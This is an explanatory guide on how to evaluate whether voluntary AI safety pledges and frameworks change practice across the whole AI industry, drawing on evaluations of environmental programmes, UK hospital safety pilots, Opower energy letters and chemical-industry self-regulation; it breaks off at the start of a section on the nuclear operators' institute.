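# How to evaluate whether voluntary AI safety programmes change the whole industry

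## What counts as change beyond the companies that took part

Voluntary AI safety programmes are schemes that AI companies join or adopt without any legal duty. A government may persuade several companies to sign a joint pledge, or one company may publish a policy for handling dangerous models. A developer may also let outsiders test a model before release on a trial basis. Governments have relied on such schemes since 2023. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that the companies police themselves under the accord.

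If six companies sign a safety pledge, an evaluator can check a year later whether they test more, publish more or delay more releases than before. That comparison covers only the pilot sites, the organisations that try a safety practice first. It does not show whether the pledge caused any improvement, because the six may have planned the same changes anyway. It also leaves out the companies that did not sign, which may have copied the six, ignored them or taken business from them. To judge whether AI development has become safer, the evaluator also needs to look for systemic change, meaning a lasting change in practice or risk across all the developers that matter, including those that never joined.

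### The programmes and the industry around them

Voluntary programmes are older in environmental policy than in AI, and evaluators there have argued about this problem for decades. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* uses the OECD's division of these programmes into three types. Governments negotiate some with industry, often under the threat of regulation. They issue others as open challenges that any firm may take up. Firms and trade associations write the rest themselves.

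The White House commitments of July 2023 are closest to the negotiated kind, because the Biden administration secured them from seven named companies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, is a company's own scheme. A trial of outside testing can be any of the three kinds, depending on who set it up. The distinction matters because results from one kind do not easily carry over to another. Harrison warns against applying lessons from legally binding Dutch covenants to loose gentlemen's agreements, and compares firms that evaluate their own programmes to students who write and mark their own exam.

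The industry that a programme might change consists of three groups. Frontier developers build models at or near the highest current capability. Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters, so anyone can download and modify the models, and the developers cannot recall the copies. Deploying firms use models in products and services. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how the groups connect: developers offer a general-purpose model through a chatbot, an open release or an interface for other software, and it ends up in many applications, possibly including safety-critical ones.

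A company can belong to more than one group, and a pledge can cover only some of its roles. Meta signed the 2023 commitments while openly releasing some of its most advanced models. But the commitments contained no rule for deciding when to deliberately release a model's parameters, as Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Governments have since acknowledged more broadly, in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) published by Government.nl, that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

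### A ladder of results

Policy evaluators separate outputs (a regulator carried out inspections) from outcomes (emissions fell) and impacts (fewer people became ill). For AI developers it helps to cut the steps finer:

1. Signing. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for severe risks.
2. Publishing a document. A signatory, meaning a company that has formally joined, posts a frontier safety framework: its policy on how it will assess and manage catastrophic risks from its models.
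3. Changing practice. The company begins to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, which it did not do before.
4. Keeping the practice when it becomes costly. The test turns up a problem in the same week that a rival launches a better model, and the company delays its own release anyway.
5. Adoption by others. A developer that never signed starts to run the same test and to act on it.
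6. Less harm. Fewer attackers succeed with the help of an AI model than would have succeeded without the programme.

These results are ordered roughly by how hard each is to establish. They can happen in a different order, since a rival can copy a document before anyone has changed what they do.

Some companies that signed the Seoul commitments did not go on to publish a safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists sixteen original signatories, four later ones and twelve published policies. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories with no policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Several of these release open-weight models, so the gap was uneven across the industry. The Seoul summit also cannot account for all twelve policies,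 because Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, eight months earlier, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

A document, in turn, is weak evidence about practice unless somebody checks. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary environmental agreements. Of these, 118 did not require firms to report monitoring results, and 47 did not require them to monitor at all. Evaluators who lack data on what they care about tend to measure softer goals instead, such as trust between business and government. Borck, Coglianese and Nash (2011) defend measuring those goals, because a change in business culture may improve the environment indirectly, though they consider them particularly hard to measure. This seems right, and a more safety-minded culture at an AI company would be a real result, but it belongs below the third rung until someone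 can point to a decision it changed.

Frameworks also change after publication. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and followed each commitment from one version to the next. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. For example, Google DeepMind's older threshold for models that speed up AI research gave a doubling of 2020–2024 rates of progress as an illustration, but the newer version refers only to "historical rates", with no number. Developers also added 173 commitments.

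Readers who relied on developers' own accounts would have missed many of these changes. Where a developer published an account of a revision, it failed to identify the change and its direction in 64% of cases, and in 30% it did not even indicate the type of commitment concerned. Language models did much of the coding in Zhu's study and no second person coded independently, though using other models as coders moved the totals by only a few points. The study covers only the text of the frameworks, and a company may test more or less than its framework promises. Still, an evaluator who reads a good framework cannot assume that its promises will hold later that year.

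Evidence for the fourth rung has to come from an occasion when safety and commercial interest conflicted. Harrison says a profit-seeking firm might volunteer to save money, to please customers and investors, or to head off regulation. A company that runs safety tests because its business customers demand them will pass every inspection while that demand lasts, but those results don't show what it would do if the demand stopped.

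When companies outside a programme adopt similar practices, it is hard to tell whether the programme was the cause. Two developers may run the same test because one copied the other, because both read the same research, or because one large customer asked both for it.

Even wide adoption does not guarantee less harm. Canada has required facilities to report their toxic releases since 1993, in the hope that public pressure would bring voluntary cuts. Total on-site releases fell by 30% by weight between 1993 and 1998. When Harrison and a colleague adjusted the figures for toxicity, they found a 9% rise, because the mix had shifted towards more poisonous substances. Someone who evaluates an AI safety programme by counting safety tests could make the same mistake if models become dangerous faster than the tests improve.

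Because disasters are rare, it is even harder to tell whether a programme makes them less likely. If a programme halved a hypothetical 2% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, the probability of a year without one would rise only from 98% to 99%, so one such year would provide almost no evidence about whether the programme worked.

### What would have happened anyway

Any claim that a programme worked depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the programme. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK Government's guidance on evaluation, recommends that evaluators consider the counterfactual before they attribute a change to a policy. Evaluators cannot observe it, so they estimate it, usually from earlier trends or similar organisations that did not take part.

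"Without the programme" can also mean either that nothing replaces the pledge or that a law does. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien left open whether the White House commitments would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was an important first step but would probably not provide enough protection. A pledge that delays a stricter law can make the industry safer than no action would, but less safe than the law would have. Harrison treats comparison with an alternative policy as the hardest standard, but the relevant one wherever voluntary and compulsory schemes are substitutes.

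Three things commonly spoil an estimate of the counterfactual.

The first is the background trend, meaning improvement or decline that would have occurred everywhere without the programme. Developers may get better at testing because research advances or the law changes. Since January 2026 a California statute has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, so a new framework from such a company is no longer clear evidence that a pledge worked. Other pledges also make it harder to identify the cause of a change. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia all signed the Dumfries House Principles, announced by December 2026. All four had signed the White House accord about two months earlier, so if their practices improve in 2027, it will be hard to tell which pledge was responsible.

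Selection means that organisations that volunteer tend to differ beforehand from those that do not. A company with a large safety team can sign a testing pledge with little extra work, since it already runs most of the tests. Comparing it with a company that has no such team then measures this earlier difference as well as the programme's effect. Selection usually makes a programme look more effective than it is, but it can also do the opposite. Harrison recounts a dispute over energy conservation schemes in which one side argued that the households and firms that joined had the most to gain and would have done less than the others without the scheme. If so, comparing them with outsiders understates the benefit. Harrison finds this more plausible for schemes that pay people to take part than for those that offer only recognition, and AI pledges look more like the latter.

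Spillover is an effect of the programme, good or bad, on organisations outside it. A developer that publishes its test methods makes them cheaper for everyone else to use. But a developer's caution can also give its competitors an advantage. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a related pressure, in which one laboratory weakens its standards and the others face market incentives to follow.

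The 33/50 program, an American scheme on toxic chemicals, shows how much these corrections can matter. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited firms to cut their releases of 17 chemicals, aiming for 33% by the end of 1992 and 50% by the end of 1995. Only 13% of the firms it contacted joined, but by 1995 total releases had fallen by 55%, and many people, including the EPA, cited the program as a success.

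Harrison re-examined that figure. The EPA had measured from 1988, and more than a quarter of the fall came before the program existed. From 1990 to 1995, participants cut their releases by 55%, while firms that had declined to join cut theirs by 36%, a difference of 19 percentage points. Since participants accounted for a little under 60% of releases, their extra cut came to about 11% of the 1990 total.

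Harrison thought even 11% was too high. The biggest polluters were the most likely to join, and they were already under public pressure after a law made them disclose their releases. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, also covered two of the chemicals, and these two accounted for 27% of the reductions after 1990.

### Adding up the effect

For a whole industry, the basic calculation is a weighted sum over developers:

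$$\text{System effect} = \sum_i w_i \left(Y_i^{\text{with}} - Y_i^{\text{without}}\right)$$

Here $Y_i$ is the outcome for developer $i$ with or without the programme, such as a safety score out of 100. The weight $w_i$ is that developer's share of whatever matters for the question, such as total risk, and the weights add up to 1. A developer's outcome includes what happens when other firms deploy its model.

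Suppose, with invented numbers, that the participants carry 60% of the weight and improve by 10 points, 6 of which would have come anyway. Non-participants carry the other 40%, and because of the programme they end up 2 points lower than they otherwise would have, perhaps because they cut corners to win customers from slower rivals. The programme's effect is

$$0.6 \times 4 - 0.4 \times 2 = 1.6 \text{ points.}$$

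A report on the participants alone would show 10 points.

Comparing participants with outsiders doesn't necessarily correct the estimate. Suppose the outsiders, too, would have gained 6 points without the programme, but gain only 4 because of the harmful spillover. An evaluator who subtracts their gain from the participants' 10 gets an effect of 6 points per participant instead of the true 4, because the programme reduced the outsiders' gain. If outsiders instead learn from the participants and gain 8 points, the same subtraction gives only 2 points per participant, although the system effect has doubled to 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. The UK Government guidance treats mixing between the two groups as "contamination" and advises evaluators to minimise it. This is hard among AI developers, who hire one another's staff and read one another's papers.

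The 11% estimate for the chemicals program has this weakness because it treats the outsiders' 36% cut as what would have happened anyway. Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020), in *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects*, separate the effect of participating from the effect of the program, which can also change firms that never join, for instance by spreading information about cleaner technology. Using data from 33/50, they found that ignoring these spillovers can lead to a significant underestimate of the program's impact. Correcting for selection would lower the 11% estimate, but correcting for spillovers would raise it, so the true effect could be larger than 11%.

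Accounting for spillovers can even reverse an evaluation's conclusion. *Evaluating Voluntary Programs with Spillovers* (Lange, 2008) studied an American partnership to increase the re-use of waste from burning coal. The scheme looked unsuccessful in the usual comparison of partners with non-partners, but the evidence pointed to success once Lange allowed for its influence on the non-partners.

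## Hospital safety and home energy pilots: why early results mislead

The coal-waste partnership that Lange studied looked like a failure because the firms outside it had improved too. British researchers had the same problem in hospitals, where they could find out what had changed by reading patients' notes and watching staff at work. An American programme that sent letters to households had nearly the opposite problem, because its results were good at first but shrank as it spread.

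### The Safer Patients Initiative

The Health Foundation, a British charity, set up the Safer Patients Initiative to test ways of making whole hospitals safer. It ran in 24 hospitals from 2004 to 2008, according to the charity's *Safer Patients Initiative* page. The four hospitals in the first phase, one in each country of the UK, aimed to halve adverse events (injuries or complications from the care itself) within two years.

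The charity invested £775,000 in each of the four hospitals. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American organisation, trained 15 to 20 "change agents" from each hospital to spread safer routines among their colleagues. The routines included charts for spotting patients who were getting worse, checks on medication and better hand hygiene. Staff tried each change on a small scale, measured the result and adjusted the change before extending it. Twenty more hospitals joined for the second phase, each with less money, and aimed to cut adverse events by 30% and deaths by 15% in 20 months.

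The Health Foundation also helped pay for an evaluation of both phases, which outside researchers designed and ran. *Large scale organisational intervention to improve patient safety in four UK hospitals* (Benning, Ghaleb and colleagues, 2011) compared the four first-phase hospitals with 18 controls outside the programme. The researchers interviewed senior managers, surveyed staff and patients, and spent about 300 hours observing medical wards. Two pharmacists checked 1,237 sets of patients' notes against fixed criteria, with the hospital and year masked. *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals* (Benning, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2011) compared nine second-phase hospitals with nine matched controls. For this phase, the researchers also examined surgical records, the use of soap and hand rub, infection rates and deaths in intensive care.

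In the first phase, the participants improved significantly more than the controls on one clinical measure, how often staff recorded a patient's breathing rate. They also improved more on one of 11 scores in the staff survey, by 0.08 points on a five-point scale, and their patients noticed cleaner bathrooms. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in prescribing errors, adverse events or deaths.

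In the second phase even the breathing-rate advantage disappeared. The staff score that had favoured the participants by 0.08 points now favoured the controls by 0.07, so the earlier result was probably noise.

Meanwhile, care had improved a good deal in both groups. Staff in both participating and control hospitals monitored vital signs more often and used far more soap and hand rub, and MRSA and *Clostridium difficile* infections fell at similar rates. Benning and colleagues said they might have reached a different conclusion without controls from the same period.

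### A worked difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences takes the change among participants and subtracts the change among comparable non-participants over the same period. The breathing-rate result from phase one is an example. Benning and colleagues measured how often staff recorded the rate in the second six hours after a patient's admission, first in the winter of 2003–04, before the programme, and again in the winter of 2006–07, just after it.

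| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four participating hospitals | 37% | 78% | +41 points |
| 18 control hospitals | 40% | 69% | +29 points |

A report on the four hospitals alone would have credited the programme with 41 points. But the controls gained 29 points without it, so the estimate is

$$(78 - 37) - (69 - 40) = 41 - 29 = 12 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The researchers reported this as a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of patients whose rate staff recorded divided by the number whose rate they did not. Based on the percentages in the table, the odds grew about 6.0-fold in the participating hospitals and 3.3-fold in the controls, a ratio of 1.8. After adjustment for patients' age and sex and for differences between hospitals, the ratio was 2.1, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.0 to 4.3, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect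 to a very large one.

This reasoning assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the programme the participants would have gained the same 29 points as the controls and reached 66%. Nobody can observe whether that is true. If the four hospitals were unusually keen and would have gained 35 points by themselves, the programme added only 6. The two groups started at similar levels, which is mildly reassuring, but one could still have been improving faster. The evaluators had only one measurement from before the programme, so they could not check whether this was the case.

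The assumption is harder to defend when the starting points are far apart. A developer that already runs 85% of recommended safety tests cannot gain 29 points, however much its competitors improve. An evaluator who compared it with a company starting from 40% would wrongly conclude that the programme had done harm, only because the developer had less room to improve.

Small samples can also produce large differences by chance. In phase two, mortality among the medical patients reviewed fell from 10.3% to 6.1% in participating hospitals and rose from 17.3% to 21.4% in the controls, a difference-in-differences of more than 8 points in the programme's favour. But reviewers classed fewer than 8% of the deaths as avoidable, so preventing all of those would have lowered mortality by less than 2 points. Benning and colleagues concluded that changes in avoidable deaths could not explain the gap.

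### When the controls improve too

If participants and controls improve equally, the programme may have done nothing, or its ideas may have been good but the controls had already picked them up elsewhere. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015) call the second situation a "rising tide" in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*. Two of the four researchers had worked on the hospital evaluations. They argue that public concern about a problem, such as hospital infections, tends to prompt both a pilot and a lot of activity everywhere else, so the pilot is tested while the whole system is improving.

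In their view, the best evidence of a rising tide is data from outside the study showing the same improvement across the whole health system. Earlier measurements showing that both groups had begun to improve before the programme started are the next best. Interviews can show that staff in both groups already wanted to change. Press articles and government reports on the problem are the weakest evidence, because they show concern rather than improvement.

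Phase two has the two strongest kinds of evidence. England-wide figures showed that hospitals were using more handwashing materials and infections were falling. Patient monitoring had also started to improve in both groups before phase two began.

The main rival explanation is contamination, in which the controls copy the participants. Chen and colleagues think this very unlikely in phase two, because the researchers chose the controls afterwards and those hospitals could not have known they were controls. This isn't fully convincing, because a hospital can copy a neighbour without knowing anybody will later compare the two.

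The programme could also have reached hospitals across England through the national patient safety campaign. During the second phase, HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, reported that lessons from the programme had informed the campaign. The campaign's new director was the chief executive of Luton and Dunstable Hospital, one of the first four pilot sites. If the campaign helped the control hospitals improve, part of their gain was a spillover from the programme. But this spillover can't explain all of the gain, since the phase one controls had made their 29-point gain by March 2007, before the second phase got going.

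An evaluator can tell a useless programme from a redundant one only by finding out what the control hospitals did. If they had adopted the same charts and scores and improved soon afterwards, the ideas probably work and the programme was unnecessary in that place at that time. If they improved by different means, their progress is not evidence for the programme's ideas. Even strong proof that hospitals were generally improving without the programme does not show whether it would work in a health system where they were not.

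A programme can also fail because it never properly reaches the people meant to carry it out. In phase one, most senior managers could describe the initiative and were enthusiastic about it, while staff on the medical wards tended to know little about it or to see it as imposed from above. One person described those involved as an elite group. The people leading the changes may have concentrated on places such as intensive care, where the tasks were better defined. Consistent with this, the Health Foundation's report on the lessons of both phases, *Safer Patients Initiative* (2011), describes significant improvements in particular wards and units but no additional effect across whole hospitals within the period studied.

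Outcomes can improve across a whole sector even when a trial randomises who joins a programme. Chen and colleagues discuss MERIT, an Australian trial that randomly assigned some hospitals to introduce emergency teams for patients whose condition was getting worse. An earlier study had found a combined rate of cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive care admissions and unexpected deaths of 26 per 1,000 admissions. When MERIT began, the rate was already about 7 per 1,000 in both groups. It then fell slightly in both, with no significant difference between them.

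Such a result may be enough for a health service to decide against buying the programme, because the programme adds too little under present conditions to be worth the cost. But the result is a poor basis for predicting what the programme would do in another country where nobody else is working on the problem.

Evaluators can account for improvement that would have happened without the programme by measuring both groups several times before it starts. They can also use a stepped wedge design, in which every site eventually gets the programme, but in random order, so that the sites still waiting show the background trend. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* gives an example of a programme that at first appeared slightly beneficial. The sites still waiting had also been improving, and once the analysts adjusted for time, the estimate pointed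 towards slight harm, though it was not statistically significant.

### Opower's home energy reports

Opower was an American company that electricity utilities paid to send letters, called Home Energy Reports, to their customers. Each letter had a graph comparing the household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in similar-sized houses, and tips for saving energy. Because the programme ran by post, it was easy to leave out a randomly chosen control group. Only about 0.6% of households asked to stop receiving the letters in the first year, so there was hardly any self-selection among households within a site.

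*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) covers 111 of these randomised trials, with 8.6 million households at 58 utilities. Each trial site was one group of customers at one utility, and some utilities ran several. At the first ten sites, the letters cut electricity use by an average of 1.67% in the first year. The average was 1.26% at the 101 later sites, and only 1.05% at the 46 of those that started after January 2012.

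Allcott tested whether an analyst with detailed data on the 508,000 households in ten successful early trials, run in different parts of the country, could have forecast the later results. One method adjusted for characteristics that had predicted larger savings, such as electric heating, which was more common in the areas that joined later. That raised the forecast to 1.92%, which was too high by about a half and further from the actual result than the unadjusted average. A second method gave more weight to early households that resembled the later ones, and its forecast of 1.66% was too high by about a third. In a nationwide programme, errors of this size would have overstated the first year's savings on electricity bills by $560 million to $920 million.

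Allcott calls this site selection bias. If $\tau_s$ is the true effect of the programme at site $s$, the bias in simply carrying the early average over to the later sites is

$$E[\tau_s \mid \text{early site}] - E[\tau_s \mid \text{later site}] = 1.67 - 1.26 = 0.41 \text{ percentage points.}$$

Randomising households within each site in the Opower trials gave a fair estimate of $\tau_s$ at that site, but did not affect which sites were in the average. The mistake was applying results from the sites that volunteered to all the others. This differs from the selection problem in the 33/50 chemicals program, where the firms that joined were not a fair comparison for those that declined.

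The founders had to approach between 50 and 100 utilities to get their first ten, and those ten were unusual in ways that mattered:

- Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to join, and their customers saved more in response to the letters.
- Investor-owned utilities mostly held back until early trials had gone well and states had tightened their conservation rules. Their customers saved less, perhaps because they were less inclined to trust or use information from the company.
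- Within a utility, managers often began with households that used a lot of electricity and had more to save. Each further site at the same utility did about 0.09 percentage points worse than the one before.

Only the last of these involved deliberately choosing the most responsive people. When the first utilities signed up, neither they nor Opower knew much about where the letters would work best. The utility characteristics that Allcott could measure accounted for just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites. Some of the rest may have little to do with who joined, because later sites also started in later years, and households may have had fewer easy savings left by 2012.

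Site selection can also make a programme look worse than it is. Organisations willing to try something new may already run several similar schemes, so one more adds little. By 2013, investor-owned utilities were over-represented among Opower's partners. Their savings were smaller, which by itself would lead to an underestimate for the whole country, but other differences outweighed this effect. The plain average of all 111 sites implied savings of $1.80 billion in the first year of a national programme, whereas Allcott estimated $1.45 billion after adjusting for the utilities' measured characteristics.

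The bias has done damage in medicine, where it can affect which treatment patients receive. In the 1990s, two large American trials tested an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. They accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates, and found the operation relatively effective. Its use nearly doubled, but later research cited by Allcott found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been better for some patients.

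Randomised trials are still worth running. At the same ten early sites, a before-and-after comparison, adjusted for weather, put the saving at 2.92% when the true figure was 1.67%. Allcott found that trial results from other places predicted a site's true effect better than a non-randomised estimate from the site itself. The better remedy for misleading early results is to choose the sites at random as well or, failing that, to work hard at recruiting reluctant ones. This is difficult in practice. In the 1980s, American officials approached 200 sites to take part in randomised trials of a job training programme, and 16 agreed.

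### Trials at the most willing AI companies

Suppose two AI developers agree to a year-long trial in which outside experts test each new model before release. During that year, several other developers also start hiring outside testers. Comparing participants with non-participants would then show little or no effect, as it did in the hospitals, and a sceptic could reasonably say that the trial had achieved nothing.

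To tell a spillover from a background trend, the evaluator would need dated records from both groups, going back several model releases before the trial. A background trend is more likely if the other developers hired testers before the trial started, while hiring them only after the trial's test methods were published would fit a spillover. Staff interviews would help, as would asking the outside testers when each company first contacted them. Since AI companies often keep such records private, it makes sense to negotiate access before the trial begins, including with companies that don't want to take part.

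The evaluator should also talk to the people who train and release the models, because a chief executive's enthusiasm for a trial is weak evidence that it has changed their work, as the medical wards showed.

Opower's experience is relevant if the trial succeeds. One of the two developers could randomly select half of its model updates for outside testing and compare how many serious faults it fixed in each half. The difference would be a good estimate of testing's effect at a company that volunteered, with staff ready to act on the findings and managers prepared to accept a delay. At a company that had refused, the same tests might produce a report that nobody acts on. In an invented example, testing leads to 10 extra fixes per release at willing developers, which carry 30% of the weight in the industry average, and 2 at the others. The industry average is then 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 extra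 fixes, less than half the 10 found in the trial.

Early results could also underestimate the benefit of outside testing. A willing company may already find most of its faults on its own, in which case a careless competitor would gain more from the same tests. A trial with only willing companies can't show which effect is larger. Even one reluctant participant would give some indication, and might be worth considerable concessions, such as more confidentiality or a smaller share of the cost.

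Companies that volunteer can also choose which model to submit, much as the utilities chose which customers would get the letters first. A company might offer the model that is easiest to test, or the one it expects to do well. The trial's organisers can prevent this by setting a rule beforehand, for instance that testers get the next three major releases. They should also publish which companies they invited and which declined, so that readers can judge how unusual the volunteers were.

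## Chemical makers and nuclear operators: two industries that policed themselves

Trials at the most willing companies leave out the reluctant ones. A trade association can bring in more of them by making a safety programme a condition of membership, as the main association of American chemical makers did in 1989. Nuclear power companies had already gone further. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, every company that ran an American nuclear power station joined a single safety institute.

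Researchers have repeatedly tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical programme, reduced its members' pollution, and the main studies found no sign that it did. The nuclear institute has a far better reputation, but nobody can test it in the same way because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison.

### What the chemical companies promised

In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The American chemical industry was already losing public trust, and the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. A single company could do little about this. Von Knebel recounts in *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)* that Dow Canada found in the early 1980s that people within six kilometres of its plants had specific opinions about Dow, while those further away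 judged it by the industry as a whole.

Responsible Care started in Canada, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association then adopted it in the United States. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, describes the programme's first decade. The association's members, about 180 companies that made most of the industry's output, had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain practices but set no standards for results. The pollution code, for example, required continuing cuts in waste, but each company chose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less office paper.

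Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote in 2000. This was partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish one another. An association board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some insurers offered discounts of up to 30% on pollution cover, depending on how far a company had carried out the programme, according to von Knebel. But the programme did not then require any outside check on what companies reported.

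### Free riding on a shared reputation

A company free rides when it enjoys a benefit that others pay for. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* treats an industry's reputation as a shared resource that any one firm can damage for the rest. The study tracked the share prices of companies with chemical operations after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. A company that had an accident lost about 1% of its expected market value within five days. Accidents also lowered other chemical companies' share prices, and this effect grew after Bhopal.

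Leaving aside any savings of its own, a company has a financial reason to pay for a safety improvement only if

$$sB > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost, $B$ is what the improvement is worth to the whole industry through a better reputation, and $s$ is the company's share of that benefit. Suppose an improvement costs $10 million and is worth $100 million to the industry. A company with a fifth of the benefit gains $20 million and goes ahead. A company with a hundredth gains $1 million and would rather leave it to others.

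This helps explain who joined Responsible Care. King and Lenox found that larger and better-known companies were more likely to be members, as one would expect if they had the most reputation to lose. So were companies that polluted more than similar firms. Membership could give them what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". If outsiders can't see how each company behaves, they treat all members alike, and a poor performer comes under less pressure than it would alone. A member might then do less about pollution than if it had never joined.

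### Did the members pollute less?

King and Lenox could test this because American factories have to report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. The number of these firms that were members grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and they compared members with non-members. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and calculated whether each facility released more or less than expected for its size and line of business that year.

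On this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox then compared each firm with itself over time, to remove the effect of any lasting differences between firms. Members still appeared to do worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This comparison depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect in either direction.

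They also checked whether each group's total emissions fell faster after the programme began. The yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among outsiders and about 2 points among members, so the difference-in-differences was 2 − 11 = −9 points. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more for outsiders than for members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, part of the 9-point gap was a helpful spillover, as in the coal-waste partnership. But anything else that pushed outsiders to catch up after 1990, such as stricter air pollution rules, would have produced the same pattern.

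The other difficulty was selection, since companies might have joined because they were struggling to cut pollution or because they were about to cut it anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for both possibilities in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001.

Their method, instrumental variables, needs a factor that affects how likely a company is to join but has no other effect on pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, and membership applies to the whole company, including its plant in Louisiana. The New Jersey pressure gives Dow no direct reason to change anything in Louisiana. If plants like the Louisiana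 one pollute more than similar plants whose owners faced no such pressure elsewhere, membership is the likely reason. They also used a second factor, whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?" (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimates that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of cuts.

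The method makes the doubtful assumption that what a company learns at one plant doesn't help it clean up another. Dow, for example, could easily use a technique from New Jersey in Louisiana. But in that example the error would make membership look better than it was, so it would not account for the finding that membership did harm. Relying on early membership of the trade association is at least as doubtful, because companies that joined a lobbying body early may differ from others in many ways.

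The same two researchers found quite different results for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, put the number prevented at only 0.66. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates favour the programme.

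One plausible explanation is that an explosion makes the news and hurts every chemical company, while a slow release of toxic waste often goes unnoticed. Companies that joined to protect a shared reputation would then work hardest on preventing accidents. King and Lenox note that a trade association can also protect its members by changing what people think of the industry, without fixing the problem. Barnett and King found that accidents did less damage to other companies' share prices after Responsible Care began, so the programme may have helped its members even though their pollution got no better.

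### What changed when auditors arrived

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, eventually made outside checks compulsory. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), it introduced voluntary peer review in 1996, announced compulsory certification in 2002 and launched it in 2005. Every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report gave his research with Lenox credit for directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

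The finished study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), compared members with other chemical plants before and after this change, covering 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

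So outside certification did not produce measurable pollution cuts under Responsible Care, perhaps because auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, and the standard set no limit on emissions. The law also covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, according to Vidovic and colleagues, so companies outside the programme had to do much of what members had promised. If members began to prepare when the association announced certification, some of the benefit would have come before 2005, and a comparison starting that year would miss it.

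The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that since 2017 its members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 39% and greenhouse gas emissions by 14%, both relative to output. These figures only compare members with their own past performance, so they can't show whether the voluntary programme changed the industry.

Responsible Care may have changed the wider industry through federal regulation. After the September 2001 attacks, the association added a security code that sorted sites by risk and asked companies to assess each site's weak points. Von Knebel argues that this code helped bring about the federal anti-terrorism standards for chemical facilities, which contain both features. An evaluator who only compared members' security with non-members' would miss this effect, because federal standards apply to both groups.

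### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Until then, many managers at electricity companies had seen nuclear plants as no different from plants that burned fossil fuels, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. Executives watched the output and left the difficult daily work to others. By the end of the year the companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which works as follows:

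1. Every company that operates a commercial power reactor in the United States is a member.
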